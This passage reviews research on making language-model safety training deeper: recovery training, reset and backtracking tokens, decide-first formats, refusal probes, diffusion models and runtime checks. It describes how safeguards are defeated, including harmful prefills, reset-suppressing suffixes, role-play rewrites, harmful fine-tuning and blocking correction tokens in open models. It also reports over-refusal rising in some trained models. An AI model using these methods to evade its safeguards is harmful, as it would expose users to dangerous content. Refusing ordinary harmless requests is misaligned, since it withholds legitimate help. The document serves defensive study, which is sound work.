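Safety training also has to survive later changes to the model. Qi and colleagues found that further training on harmless data weakened safety less in their recovery-trained model than in the original. Training on harmful data could still undo the recovery-trained model's safety, though often less completely than it did the original's.

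They also tried protecting the first words directly, with a training objective that limits how much the probabilities of the first five tokens can change. Once training has made a token about 4.5 times as likely, the token's gradient keeps 9% of its usual weight if the token is second to fifth in the response, and 93% if it comes later. After training on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat's attack success rate was 4.6% with this limit and 88.9% without it. A company that trains models for its customers could impose this limit, but people who train an open model themselves can leave it out.

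Zhou and colleagues report an even lower rate of 1.8% for a model trained with Causal GRPO, without a special limit during the later training. However, they took their harmful training requests from the same set of 330 instructions that this test normally uses. The model may therefore have been trained to refuse some of the test requests, which would make its safety seem more durable than it is.

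### Does the training teach recovery in general?

A model with a general ability to recover would also recover after harmful passages longer than those in its training. Lyu and colleagues used 50-token passages in both kinds of recovery training. Lengthening the harmful opening from 50 to 100 tokens roughly doubled the failure rate, from 9% to 21% with training on bad openings and from 11% to 21% with training on the worst insertion points. The training had therefore partly just moved the point of failure to longer passages. Qi and colleagues trained on openings of up to 100 tokens but tested only up to 40, so their low failure rates don't show what happens beyond the trained range.

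Training a model to recover from bad openings also helps at some positions where it never practised. When harmful text was inserted later in the response, this training prevented 60% to 76% of the failures that occurred after training on ordinary refusals. It was still much less effective there than training on the worst points, and Lyu and colleagues conclude that it transfers poorly. The weaker results on Gemma's openings show that transfer in the other direction is not guaranteed either.

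The method of Yuan and colleagues also worked in French, Spanish, German and Chinese, although its safety data were entirely in English. The model even stayed safe after an opening that apologised and then agreed to answer, so it didn't simply treat an apology as a complete refusal. However, this test used only one fixed opening, and an attacker could try many.

In a harder test, Kumar and colleagues used three attack programs to search for new weaknesses in each trained model. The curriculum lowered the programs' success rates in every case. But the program that uses another model to repeatedly rewrite the request did nearly as well against the curriculum-trained Llama model as against the one trained with standard DPO.

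Attacks that disguise the request may also succeed because the model is less able to recognise the harm, which practice at stopping doesn't address. A prefill leaves the harmful request undisguised, so the model mainly needs a stronger tendency to act on what it has recognised. In experiments by Chua and colleagues, disguising a request as code also weakened the model's internal signal of harm. Practice at every token can still help if the harm becomes clearer as the model writes, which may be why it worked better against the coding attack than training on bad openings alone. Even with this practice, the attack succeeded more than a fifth of the time.

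## Training models to discard or rewrite what they have written

A model that refuses partway through a response leaves the harmful part in place. With backtracking, the model instead marks text it has already written as discarded and writes a replacement. The model still only adds tokens, but one or more of them are special tokens that act as commands, which software outside the model carries out on the text that the user receives.

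### Starting again after a reset token

Zhang and colleagues trained models to write a reset token when a response had become unsafe. The service then returns only the text after the token. The discarded text stays in the model's context while it writes the new response, which the researchers think can help make that response safer.

Each training example has a request x, a safe response y⁺ and a harmful response y⁻. The researchers cut the harmful response at random points until Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, judged the opening h to be unsafe, so that the opening contained something for the model to recognise. If R is the reset token, supervised fine-tuning minimises

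E[−log p(R, y⁺ | x, h)] + E[−log p(y⁺ | x)]

The first term teaches the model to reset after a harmful opening and then write the safe response. The second is ordinary fine-tuning on safe responses. As in Qi and colleagues' recovery examples, the loss excludes the harmful tokens.

This stage had little effect by itself. On a test of 1,033 harmful requests, Gemma-2-2B reset in 2.4% of its responses and Llama-3-8B in 0.2%. The researchers then used DPO with two kinds of preference pair, where s is a random opening of the safe response.

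| Preferred response | Rejected response | What the pair teaches |
|---|---|---|
| h, R, y⁺ | y⁻ | Reset after a harmful opening |
| y⁺ | s, R, y⁻ | Don't reset after a safe opening |

After DPO, the models reset in 60.6% and 49.9% of their responses to the same requests. Many of these resets must have been unnecessary, since a Llama model trained on the same data without backtracking gave harmful answers to only 5.2% of the requests. In one published example, the model declined a request, reset, and declined again. The second kind of pair may be partly responsible, because its rejected response contains both a needless reset and a harmful answer. A model can therefore lower the loss by making harmful text less likely after a reset, without resetting less often.

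The table shows the percentage of requests that led to a harmful response, for the backtracking models and for models trained on the same data without backtracking.

| How the researchers drew responses | Gemma, ordinary | Gemma, backtracking | Llama, ordinary | Llama, backtracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely token at every step | 10.8 | 6.1 | 5.2 | 1.5 |
| One random sample | 25.2 | 7.6 | 14.4 | 2.8 |
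| At least one harmful response in ten samples | over 80 | 39 | 66 | 16 |

Backtracking helped most when the model sampled at random, which is when a response is most likely to start badly by chance. Ten tries still produced a harmful response from the better model for about one request in six. The backtracking models had learned to reset after openings that the classifier Llama Guard 2 had flagged. Llama Guard 2 also judged these results, so a different judge might find a smaller improvement.

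The training had no consistent effect on helpfulness. On a conversation test scored out of ten, Gemma's score fell from 5.20 to 4.96 and Llama's rose from 6.68 to 7.12.

Resetting also takes time. On the harmful requests, the first token of Llama's final response arrived about a second later on average, and the model produced 12% fewer useful tokens per second. Lowering the reset token's logit by 5 removed most of this slowdown and kept the model about as safe. The models almost never reset on ordinary requests.

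### Replacing only the faulty part

A reset suits a response that should have been a refusal from the start, but it discards too much when a long and useful answer contains one offensive sentence. In *BSAFE*, Sel, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to replace only that sentence. The model writes a token that marks the start of a correction, repeats the faulty passage word for word, writes a second token, then gives the replacement and continues. Separate policies, such as those on toxicity or bias, can have separate tokens, so a developer can make each kind of correction more or less likely. A medical researcher, for instance, might want to switch off corrections to medical information.

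The method needs examples of answers that turn harmful partway through, so the researchers had Gemma2 27B write 128,000 questions with such answers and a safe replacement for each harmful passage. Unlike the training for resets, this method trains the model to write harmful text, although only as a quotation that the software should remove.

In a test of 100 answers that began helpfully and then turned toxic, an ordinary Gemma2 9B chat model continued harmfully in 52% of cases and the BSAFE version in 9%. A third version, which the paper describes as using resets, continued harmfully in 45%. But the paper attributes this version's method to Qi and colleagues, who trained models to refuse after a bad opening and had no reset token. The test answers also had the same form as BSAFE's training data. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that replacing a passage works better than starting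 again.

The correction tokens can also help preserve safety when a company trains the model further. Sel and colleagues protected the positions in the new training text where the original model gave these tokens a combined probability above 1%. At those positions, they trained the model to preserve the tokens' probabilities rather than to predict the new text. After training on 100 harmful examples, this model continued prefilled openings with harmful text 7.7% of the time, compared with 80.3% when the researchers protected only the first few tokens of each response.

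Many of the same researchers simplified the method in *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026). Their model writes one token for the kind of violation and another for the number of tokens to delete, then continues from the last safe point. Because it no longer has to repeat the faulty passage, each correction took an average of 73 fewer tokens.

They also found that training on the BSAFE data made ordinary answers worse. Gemini 2.0 preferred the BSAFE-trained model's answers to those of a standard chat model only 28.2% of the time. The earlier paper, which tested only mathematics, had reported almost no loss of ability. The researchers attribute the decline in quality to generic questions and poor answers in the generated data, and to safe continuations that differed from what the trained model would have written.

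Each example in their new data starts with a good answer written by the model itself. Another model inserts a harmful passage at a random point where it fits the context. The original answer then provides the exact place to return to and a safe continuation in the model's own style. With these data, the trained model won 49.4% of comparisons, so the loss of quality almost disappeared.

The model was trained on 300,000 such examples, then on its own responses with GRPO. A second language model, the critic, looked for violations and checked whether each deletion was necessary and whether the replacement was safe and useful. The table gives the range of attack success rates, in percent, across five Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 9 billion parameters.

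| Training | Harmful requests | Harmful text inserted partway through an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat training | 24–28 | 68–81 |
| Reinforcement learning without backtracking | 22–25 | 61–72 |
| Backtracking examples only | 14–17 | 3–6 |
| Backtracking examples, then reinforcement learning | 1–2 | 3–7 |

The examples were enough to teach the model to recover from inserted passages, which resemble those in the training data. For harmful requests, where the model writes any bad start itself, most of the improvement came from training on its own responses. This is some of the clearest evidence that recovering from supplied text and recovering from self-written text are partly separate skills. Scores on four tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics changed by no more than 0.3 percentage points.

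*Self-ReSET* (2026) applies a similar idea to reasoning models. It records the unsafe reasoning that a model produces during training and has the model practice recovering from that starting point.

### Repairing insecure code

Deleting a mistake is also useful when the request is harmless. A model writing a program may include a security flaw and then build more code on it. *Autoregressive, Yet Revisable* (Yang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Stream of Revision, which lets a model repair such a flaw while it is still writing.

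The model writes a trigger token, quotes the faulty code between two markers, and writes the repair between two more. Software then replaces the last occurrence of the quoted code. While the model is quoting, the software gives zero probability to any token that would make the quotation differ from the existing code. In 36 of 355 cases without this restriction, the model quoted code that didn't exist. The researchers also tried having the model give line numbers, but these were often wrong and sometimes exceeded the program's length. The method that deletes a set number of tokens also depends on counting, though only back from the current position.

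The training examples came from public records of security flaws in C and C++ programs, with the code before and after each repair. About 1,000 examples were enough to teach models to make repairs. Models trained on a less carefully selected set of more than 8,000 wrote code that was about as secure but made more unnecessary revisions. The table shows the percentage of Qwen2.5-7B's programs that passed automatic security checks in a test of secure programming, and the average number of tokens per task.

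| Version | C | C++ | Tokens read | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.4 | 76.0 | 113 | 205 |
| Trained on the repaired code only | 66.5 | 78.2 | 113 | 207 |
| Separate steps to write, check and repair | 70.9 | 82.2 | 743 | 481 |
| Stream of Revision | 73.8 | 83.5 | 113 | 220 |

The model in the second row was trained on the same secure code but on no examples of revising, and it improved much less. Most of the benefit therefore came from learning to revise.

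The ability partly carried over to other programming languages. Qwen2.5-7B improved in all four languages that were absent from the revision examples, but the other two models tested got worse in one or two of them. About a third of the 40 revisions the researchers inspected were unrelated to security and only reorganised the code. Only 4 of 322 revised programs went from valid to invalid syntax.

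### One correction by four methods

A harmless example shows the differences in token use. A user asks for a vegetarian pasta recipe, and the model writes "Boil the pasta. Fry the onions. Chop the tomatoes. Grate the cheese. Add the bacon." It then corrects "bacon" to "beans". If each word and each full stop is one token, the draft and the corrected recipe have 20 tokens each.

| Method | Draft tokens kept | Draft tokens discarded | Replacement tokens | Commands and quotations | Total written |
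|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reset | 0 | 20 | 20 | 1 | 41 |
| Repeat the last sentence and replace it | 16 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 30 |
| Step back four tokens | 16 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 26 |
| Quote one word and replace it | 19 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 27 |

With a reset, the model has to write four good sentences again and may introduce a new mistake. Stepping back requires the least new text here because the model noticed the problem at once. If it had written another sentence first, it would have had to delete that sentence too, but it could still have quoted and replaced the single word. A reset is a better fit for a refusal because the whole draft has to go and the replacement is short, so the model writes little new text and can't leave part of the harmful answer behind.

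### The model has to notice the problem

These commands help only if the model uses them. *Reviser* (2026) describes small models that can delete tokens as they write. When the researchers inserted an unwanted token, a model that wasn't trained to correct itself gave deletion a probability of zero. Models with this training deleted an accidentally repeated word with a probability of 0.82 to 0.87. The ability to revise may also achieve little when a model can't identify what to improve. *Sumi* (2026) tests a diffusion model that can overwrite any of its tokens. Extra passes changed at most 1% of the final tokens and didn't raise accuracy, although the model may already have been near its limit on those tasks.

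Zhang and colleagues point out that harmful text should be easier to notice than a factual mistake, because the harm is often plain once it is written. But their models still missed some obvious cases. One wrote a long threatening message for a user who claimed to be a film director, and never reset.

Better training can raise the detection rate, as DPO did for resets, but it can also produce false alarms. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, DPO made the model revise about three times as often as supervised fine-tuning did, with similar security. Training with a critic seems to avoid many of these false alarms by penalising unnecessary deletions. The critic doesn't have to be very accurate. When Sel and colleagues replaced a critic that was about 98% accurate with one that was 82% accurate, harmful requests still succeeded only 2% to 4% of the time.

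Another solution is to use a separate program to detect flaws. *SecReason* (2026) runs a code analyser on each statement as soon as the model completes it. The analyser can't check an incomplete statement, and if it ran only after the whole program was written, later code might already depend on the flaw.

### Attacks on the special token

An attacker might try to keep the model from ever writing the reset token. Zhang and colleagues built an attack to do this, assuming an attacker who knows the model's weights and how backtracking works but can't put the reset token in a request or change its probability directly. The attack searched for a suffix that would make harmful text likely and the reset token unlikely at every position, and it used about four times as much computing power as the standard suffix search. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

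| Attack | Gemma, ordinary | Gemma, backtracking | Llama, ordinary | Llama, backtracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeable opening | 50.4 | 11.6 | 85.0 | 2.6 |
| Optimised suffix | 77.0 | 32.0 | 62.5 | 16.5 |
| Suffix that also suppresses resets | 82.0 | 27.5 | 73.0 | 21.0 |
| Long role-play request improved by a search program | 82.0 | 60.0 | 84.0 | 37.0 |

The specialised attack suppressed the token, cutting the share of responses in which Llama reset from 69% with the standard suffixes to 36.5%. But the attack's success rate on Llama rose only from 16.5% to 21%, and on Gemma it fell slightly. The attacker has to keep the reset improbable at every token of a long answer, which is much harder than changing the first few words. Sel and colleagues ran a version of the same attack on their own model and found that it succeeded no more often than the standard suffixes, with success rates of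 4.7% and 4.3% on two sets of requests.

The role-play requests succeeded more often than the specialised attack, although they didn't target the reset token. Against Llama, they succeeded 37% of the time even though the model reset in 84.5% of its responses. Only 15.5% of responses had no reset, so more than half of the successes must have come after one. In those cases, the model discarded its draft and then wrote something harmful again, perhaps because the misleading request was still in its context.

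Zhang and colleagues mention that the service could simply return a fixed refusal whenever the model resets. That would stop harmful second attempts, but it would also turn every unnecessary reset into a refusal, including any on harmless requests.

All of these results depend on the service controlling the special tokens. Someone who runs an open model can block them or read the discarded text. In one model that Sel and colleagues trained, blocking the tokens raised the success rate of harmful requests from 1% to 18%.

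### Text the user has already read

Backtracking conflicts with streaming, because a service can delete text from the screen but can't make users forget what they have already read. *The Streaming Rollback Problem* (tianpan.co, 2026) says that "a human's screen has no rollback log". Deleting harmful instructions also does little good if the user has saved a copy.

The conflict is greatest for resets, which can come at any point and discard the whole response. Until the response is complete, a service can't be sure that any word will be kept. The extra second that Zhang and colleagues measured is the delay before the first word that is kept. To hide every discarded draft, a service would have to hold back the full response until it was finished, and the user would wait much longer.

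Stepping back a few tokens needs less delay. Sel and colleagues propose that the service keep a small buffer of recent tokens and delete from it when the model issues a command. If the buffer holds 20 tokens and the model writes 50 a second, the text reaches the user 0.4 seconds late. When the model retracts passages as soon as it finishes writing them, the user sees none of a 15-token passage but the first 40 tokens of a 60-token one. A model that tends to finish a sentence before it changes course, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did, would need a buffer at least as long as its longest harmful sentence.

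Stream of Revision shows ordinary code immediately and hides only the commands and repairs until they are complete. This is reasonable for programming, since a security flaw does no damage until someone runs the program, and by then the repair is in place. Harmful instructions, however, may do damage as soon as someone reads them.

### Whether a safe retreat encourages risk

Letting a model retract what it has written weakens the incentive to get the text right the first time. The rewards Sel and colleagues used in reinforcement learning illustrate this concern.

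| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Writes a safe response without deleting anything | 1 |
| Writes a violation and leaves it | −1 |
| Deletes text that contained no violation | −0.5 |
| Deletes a violation and continues safely and usefully | 1 |
| Deletes a violation but continues badly | −0.2 |

A violation followed by a good correction earns as much as a response that was safe throughout. If a model always notices its violations and corrects them well 95% of the time, a bad start earns an average of 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−0.2) = 0.94, only 0.06 less than a safe start. If the model could not delete text, a violation would earn 2 points less than a safe response. The training therefore does very little to discourage bad starts in a model that corrects itself well.

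The available evidence doesn't show that training models to backtrack made them more likely to write harmful responses. The model that Sel and colleagues tested gave harmful responses to 18% of harmful requests when its deletion commands were blocked, compared with 24% for the ordinary chat model and 22% for one trained with reinforcement learning but without backtracking. Zhang and colleagues got a similar result with their Llama model. Lowering the reset token's logit by 20, which makes its odds nearly 500 million times smaller, doubled the rate of harmful responses to about 3%, still below the 5.2% for the model trained without backtracking.

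These comparisons count only responses that end up harmful. Neither test would detect whether a model starts harmful responses more often but corrects itself in ordinary words when it can't use the special token. This might happen, and it would matter on a streaming service, where users may see the harmful starts. Researchers could check directly by having a judge read the discarded drafts and comparing how often they contain harm with how often an ordinary model's responses of the same length do. A developer who found an increase could lower the reward for a corrected violation to slightly less than 1, so that avoiding a violation would always earn a higher reward than correcting one.

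## Models that decide first, draft in private or write out of order

Besides letting a model retract a bad start, designers can change when it commits to a response. The model can reason in private, state a decision before it replies, or fill in the response out of order. These designs also test whether early commitment causes the weakness, because if it does, changing when or how a model commits should change the failures too.

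### Reasoning about the rules first

Reasoning models write a private draft, often called a chain of thought, before the answer. This lets them consider a request before the user sees anything, somewhat like speakers who can check planned words before saying them. But developers often train this ability on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and that training doesn't necessarily teach a model to think about safety.

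OpenAI's deliberative alignment uses the draft for that purpose. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* describes two stages of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to recall the relevant safety rules in its draft and reason about how they apply. In reinforcement learning, a judge model that takes safety into account scores the model's own responses.

OpenAI used this method on its GPT-OSS models. That may be why strongly worded openings never worked on GPT-OSS-120B when it reasoned first in the tests by Li and colleagues. On average, reasoning helped the 32 open models only slightly. A draft alone doesn't seem to be enough, and what the model has learned to do with it probably matters more. This comparison isn't proof, because the models differ in many other ways.

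### Drafts that settle the outcome early

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* studied when reasoning models decide whether to refuse. The researchers sampled five drafts for each of 1,946 harmful or borderline requests, then five answers from each draft, and scored each answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). For each request, they compared the variation in scores across all 25 answers with the variation among answers from the same draft. In an example with only two drafts, if every answer from one scores 0 and every answer from the other scores 1, the standard deviation is 0.5 overall and 0 within each draft, so the outcome depends entirely on the draft.

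Holding the draft fixed reduced the variation in answers in all four models tested. Some of this reduction would happen by chance, because a set of five answers tends to vary less than a set of 25. If a model refused a request at random half the time, the expected standard deviation would fall from about 0.49 to 0.43. But in each model, the standard deviation for some requests fell from about 0.5 to nearly zero, which chance can't explain.

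The researchers then took 32 such requests for each of two models, cut each draft off after every sentence in turn, and had the model finish each shortened draft ten times. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek trained on R1's output, the first sentence often settled the outcome. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome was settled more gradually.

For one request, the DeepSeek model nearly always complied when its draft opened by treating the request as its own problem to solve, with an average score of 0.98. It always refused when the draft opened by noting that someone else was asking. The same two openings scored 1.00 and 0.13 in another model trained on R1's output, so both models may have learned the association from R1. However, another opening that treated the request as the model's own problem scored only 0.18, so the pattern has exceptions.

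In these cases, the draft has the same weakness as an ordinary response. GPT-OSS-20B may be less affected because of its explicit safety training, which DeepSeek has not documented for its small models. But the researchers chose requests whose outcome depended on the draft, so the results don't show how often the first sentence determines the outcome.

### Refusals that fade before the answer

A model can also detect a harmful request throughout its draft and still comply. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* reports this pattern in several reasoning models that do poorly on safety tests. The researchers trained a probe to predict refusals from activations and applied it throughout the draft. The predicted chance of a refusal rose, plateaued at about the same level as in safer models, then dropped sharply at the tokens that close the draft.

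Safer models such as Qwen3-Thinking showed little or no drop at those closing tokens. This suggests that the drop in unsafe models isn't just the probe being inaccurate on tokens that are nearly the same for every request. Disabling about 3% of the attention heads, chosen because they lowered the probe's score, also brought the attack success rate of unsafe models below 10%.

More reasoning made the problem worse in these models. When the researchers cut the draft short and forced an answer, the drop was smaller and the model refused more often. But the fault may be fairly easy to repair. Further training on less than 2% of the available safety data, selected for the largest drops, reduced the attack success rate on harmful requests to below 5%.

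The remedy depends on where the failure occurs. If a model commits to complying in the first sentence of its draft, the draft needs a better start. If it drafts a refusal but then complies in its answer, the answer needs to follow the draft more closely.

### Early commitment in ordinary reasoning

The outcome of a draft can also be settled early in tasks that don't involve safety. In *How Language Models Fail*, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) studied wrong answers in mathematics, science and programming. They trained a classifier to predict a wrong answer from the model's uncertainty about each token, using either the whole draft or only its first 128 to 2,048 tokens.

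In 14 of 23 combinations of model and test, an opening stretch predicted failure better than the whole draft did. Thoria and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had committed to a wrong path early. In the other nine, uncertainty kept building and later tokens still helped predict failure.

The evidence for early commitment is weaker than the count suggests. The pooled advantage of the opening stretch was only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers also put combinations in the "committed" group because an opening stretch had done better, so the finding that it did better in all 14 isn't independent confirmation. And a model may still be able to recover after the point where failure becomes easiest to predict.

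GPT-OSS-20B fell into the committed group on two tests and the uncertain group on two others. So a token-by-token model with unchanged weights can fail by committing early on some tests but not on others.

### Stating a decision before the reply

Committing early can be useful if the model commits to the right thing. Before every reply, the model in *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) briefly assesses what the user really wants and whether it could cause harm, then states its decision as COMPLY or REFUSE.

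The method is meant for harmful requests that a user spreads over several innocent-looking messages. The researchers trained models with GRPO on scripted conversations, half of them harmful. Because they knew which conversations were harmful, they could simply give a reward of 1 if the last decision was correct and a reply followed, and 0 otherwise. Without the requirement for a reply, a model could have earned the reward by writing REFUSE and stopping. Another version had a judge score the reply and allowed a third decision, to redirect the user safely.

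The table gives percentages. The last two columns cover XSTest and XSB, two sets of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

| Model and version | Safe replies, average of five tests | Safe replies to attacks written by people | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, XSB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 59.9 | 38.0 | 10.0 | 30.0 |
| Llama, instructed to use the format | 66.3 | 44.3 | 8.0 | 33.8 |
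| Llama, rewarded for the decision | 90.4 | 58.5 | 20.4 | 54.4 |
| Llama, rewarded by a judge | 92.9 | 71.1 | 21.6 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 46.1 | 22.3 | 7.2 | 15.6 |
| Qwen3, instructed to use the format | 71.8 | 46.9 | 14.8 | 37.9 |
| Qwen3, rewarded for the decision | 93.4 | 75.2 | 26.4 | 56.8 |
| Qwen3, rewarded by a judge | 87.6 | 63.1 | 16.8 | 42.6 |

The format alone helped, but training helped much more. The researchers call the loss of helpfulness modest, but over-refusal on XSTest at least doubled in every trained version, and on XSB it reached 57%. The attacks were also fixed scripts that couldn't adapt to the new format.

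Most of the protection came from the decision. When the researchers trained a model to write only the assessment, safety fell on every test, and against human-written attacks it fell below the original model's. Training with only the decision reduced safety much less, though it increased over-refusal. So assessing a request seems to do little good unless the model also commits to a conclusion.

A stated decision also protects against unlucky sampling. The researchers drew 12 responses to each of 104 direct harmful requests at varied settings, and the trained models almost never switched to COMPLY. The untrained Llama model occasionally switched, and about two thirds of those responses were harmful.

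*ShallowDefend* also tests how quickly the protection fades. The researchers set the decision to REFUSE, added the first few tokens of a harmful reply and had the model continue. In the untrained models, a few harmful tokens removed most of the protection. Protection faded gradually in the trained Llama model, but the trained Qwen3 model did only slightly better than its untrained version. With enough harmful text, protection declined in every model.

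Users who can write only their own messages can't carry out this attack, so the researchers treat it as outside the method's scope. But the attack shows that the models still tend to continue the most recent text, even when it contradicts a decision they have just stated. Training weakened this tendency somewhat. When the researchers forced the decision to COMPLY, the trained models remained far safer than the untrained ones, so training had changed the replies as well as the decisions.

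### Filling in masked positions

Models that reason or decide first still write from left to right, but diffusion language models don't have to. Most start with a response made up entirely of masks, which are placeholders for tokens. In each pass, the network reads the prompt and the whole response, predicts a token for every masked position and keeps some of the predictions, often those it is most confident about. The passes continue until no masks remain. Two open models, LLaDA (8 billion parameters) and Dream (7 billion), work this way.

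Suppose a schedule calls for a share a of the positions to be full before a pass and a share b after it. The basic method fills each remaining mask with probability

(b − a) / (1 − a)

With four equal passes, the probabilities are 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 and 1.

Writing out of order doesn't necessarily allow a model to revise. *The Tokens Strike Back* (Yusuf, Shin and colleagues, 2026) explains that in the basic method, a filled position never changes. Remasking methods turn some filled positions back into masks, so the model predicts them again. Uniform-state models have no masks, and any token can change in any pass.

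LLaDA and Dream are a useful test when they use the basic method, because they don't have to write from left to right but, like an ordinary chat model, can't change a token once it's written.

### The first tokens filled in, wherever they stand

In *A2D*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) repeated the KL comparison on LLaDA with 150 harmful requests. They filled in harmful answers in three orders: left to right, most confident first, and at random. In every order, the base and chat models' predictions differed most for the tokens filled in first and soon became similar. Part of this decline would probably occur anyway, as in left-to-right models. But the pattern followed the order in which tokens were filled in, so shallow alignment doesn't depend on the first words of the text.

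In *Beyond Token Positions*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested the effect on behaviour by placing an agreeable phrase or a refusal at different positions in a masked 128-token response and having the model fill in the rest. The table gives attack success rates, in percent, by the phrase's position.

| Model and phrase | No phrase | Start | One eighth in | One quarter in | Halfway | Three quarters in |
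|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA chat, agreeable | 1 | 94 | 72 | 51 | 38 | 30 |
| Dream chat, agreeable | 2 | 74 | 32 | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| LLaDA base, refusal | 86 | 8 | 17 | 35 | 35 | 42 |
| Dream base, refusal | 66 | 11 | 25 | 36 | 49 | 60 |

Phrases had the most effect at the start of the response, perhaps partly because a later phrase leaves less room for text that follows from it. But an agreeable phrase even three quarters of the way through raised LLaDA's rate from 1% to 30%. In one published example, the model began with a refusal but gave harmful content after the supplied phrase.

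When a refusal word was already the most likely token for some position, making the model fill it in during the first few passes lowered the attack success rate. Doing this after about the eighth pass had little effect on the base models.

Many unsafe responses showed signs of a refusal that the model never wrote. In 98% of LLaDA's unsafe responses and 96% of Dream's, a word linked to refusing was at some point the most likely token for one of the first 16 positions, but the models filled in such a word in only 4% and 2% of cases. These figures may exaggerate how close the models came to refusing, because the words counted for Dream include "really" and "information". The signal's duration is more informative. In LLaDA, it lasted an average of 21 consecutive passes in safe responses and only 7 in unsafe ones.

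Wang and colleagues' defence fills in a refusal word once the signal has lasted three passes. On one set of harmful requests, it lowered the attack success rate from 29% to 23% for LLaDA and from 10% to 5% for Dream. Accuracy in mathematics hardly changed.

*Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context* (2026) is more optimistic about the basic design of diffusion models. It argues that their repeated passes gradually suppress unsafe text, which helps them resist attacks designed for left-to-right models. But it also reports that placing a harmful request inside a harmless structure defeats this protection, even in Google's Gemini Diffusion.

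### Reopening filled positions

Reopening tokens should largely solve the problem if their permanence is the main cause. *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* (Lee, Han and Kim, 2026) first measured how often harmful tokens stay harmful in LLaDA. In successful attacks, 80% of the tokens whose activations looked harmful when the model filled them in still looked harmful 32 passes later.

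Their defence checks the first 32 tokens of the response with a small classifier. If the tokens look unsafe, the defence turns them back into masks, also masks 80% of the user's prompt, and has the model try again. Throughout, it pushes activations that look harmful towards a refusal. On one set of requests, this lowered LLaDA's average attack success rate from 41.4% to 22.7%, but Dream's only from 18.5% to 17.3%.

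Removing the model's own text achieved little while the prompt stayed in place. An attack that surrounds the masks with harmful text succeeded against LLaDA 85.5% of the time without the defence, 82.0% when the defence left the prompt unmasked, and 63.4% when it masked most of the prompt too. The same problem may affect models that discard a draft with a reset token. Masking most of the prompt is drastic, though, because it may hide the user's request from the model, and counting refusals doesn't measure whether the answers are still relevant.

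Late checks were also less effective. Against Dream, the attack succeeded 59.3% of the time when the check came a quarter of the way through the response and 76% when it came at the end.

Uniform-state models go further by allowing every token to change, but this doesn't make them safe. Yusuf and colleagues gave two such models the beginnings of toxic passages. One of them continued unsafely 68.5% of the time, or 45.9% with the researchers' defence. Because the models were continuing passages rather than answering requests, this is a poor test of whether a chat model would recover. But it does show that a model must have learned to prefer safer tokens as well as being able to revise them.

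Results in this research can depend heavily on which judge scores the responses. When Yusuf and colleagues tested another group's defence on Dream, it cut the attack success rate from 82.0% to 33.3% according to one judge. A second judge rated 84.0% of the defended responses unsafe, slightly more than without the defence.

### Training a model to stop at any stage

The largest improvement came from changing the training. Jeung and colleagues masked random positions in harmful answers and trained models to fill each one with the token that ends a response. They also trained the models to restore the original tokens in safe answers. The share of masked positions varied, which trained the models to stop at every stage of writing. Yuan and colleagues similarly trained left-to-right models to refuse at every position.

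The table compares this method with ordinary refusal training on LLaDA. It gives attack success rates in percent.

| Attack | Original | Ordinary refusal training | Trained to stop at any position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 14.6 | 5.0 | 2.1 |
| Request rewritten repeatedly by another model | 77.5 | 65.4 | 12.3 |
| Disguised request | 56.5 | 41.7 | 16.7 |
| Harmful opening | 69.6 | 65.8 | 1.9 |
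| Harmful text around the masks | 82.9 | 79.6 | 1.3 |

On Dream, the method cut the average over the same attacks from 40.2% to 2.8%. General ability changed little, and the researchers report no refusals of harmless requests on XSTest. A service can also use the probability of the ending token as a warning signal and stop after the first pass when it is high.

### What survives each change

Reasoning privately or stating a decision first makes the first word of a model's reply less important, but the model can still commit to what it has already written. The first sentence of a private draft can settle the outcome, or the draft can drop a refusal at its end. Enough harmful text can also override a stated decision to refuse.

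Diffusion models do not have to write from left to right, but text they have already produced can still commit them to an answer. A phrase agreeing to a request can lead to a harmful answer even when it appears halfway through the response. Deleting text does not remove the prompt's influence, so the model can produce the same kind of answer again.

The training method in *A2D* nearly eliminated failures after supplied harmful text, without changing the order in which the model writes or whether its tokens are permanent. This is strong evidence that what a model has learned matters more than how it generates text. Most of the remaining failures in LLaDA involved rewritten or disguised requests, which the model may not recognise as harmful.

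## Checks during generation and limits on prefilling in deployed services

Besides relying on training, companies that run chat models can check each response while the model writes it and stop the output if they find harmful content. They can also refuse to let users write the opening of the response.

### Reopening the assistant's turn

Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse mainly at the start of its turn, just after the assistant header. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) uses this tendency instead of trying to correct it. At regular intervals, such as every 100 tokens, the system temporarily copies the conversation so far and adds the assistant header to the end of the copy. The model then processes the copy as if it were starting a new turn, when it is most likely to refuse.

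The system has two versions. In the "rethinking" version, the model writes up to 20 tokens after the new header. If they contain a refusal, the service sends the refusal to the user and ends the response. Otherwise it discards the copy, and the original response continues. The other version uses a linear probe instead of generated text. The probe computes a weighted sum of the activations at the inserted header, and the service stops the response if the sum is too high. Neither version changes the model's weights.

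To train the probe, the researchers collected about 20,000 harmless responses and 10,000 harmful ones, cut each to 500 tokens and inserted the header every 25 tokens. The probe was more than 99.5% accurate on responses it had not seen.

The table compares the two versions with other defences for Gemma-2-9B. The first column of figures gives the range across four sets of harmful requests, each with a harmful opening of 500 tokens. The second covers harmless requests from XSTest.

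| Defence | Harmful responses refused or stopped (%) | Harmless requests refused or stopped (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–1 | 14.0 |
| Recovery training | 47–61 | 12.8 |
| Asking the model if its response was harmful | 95–99 | 20.6 |
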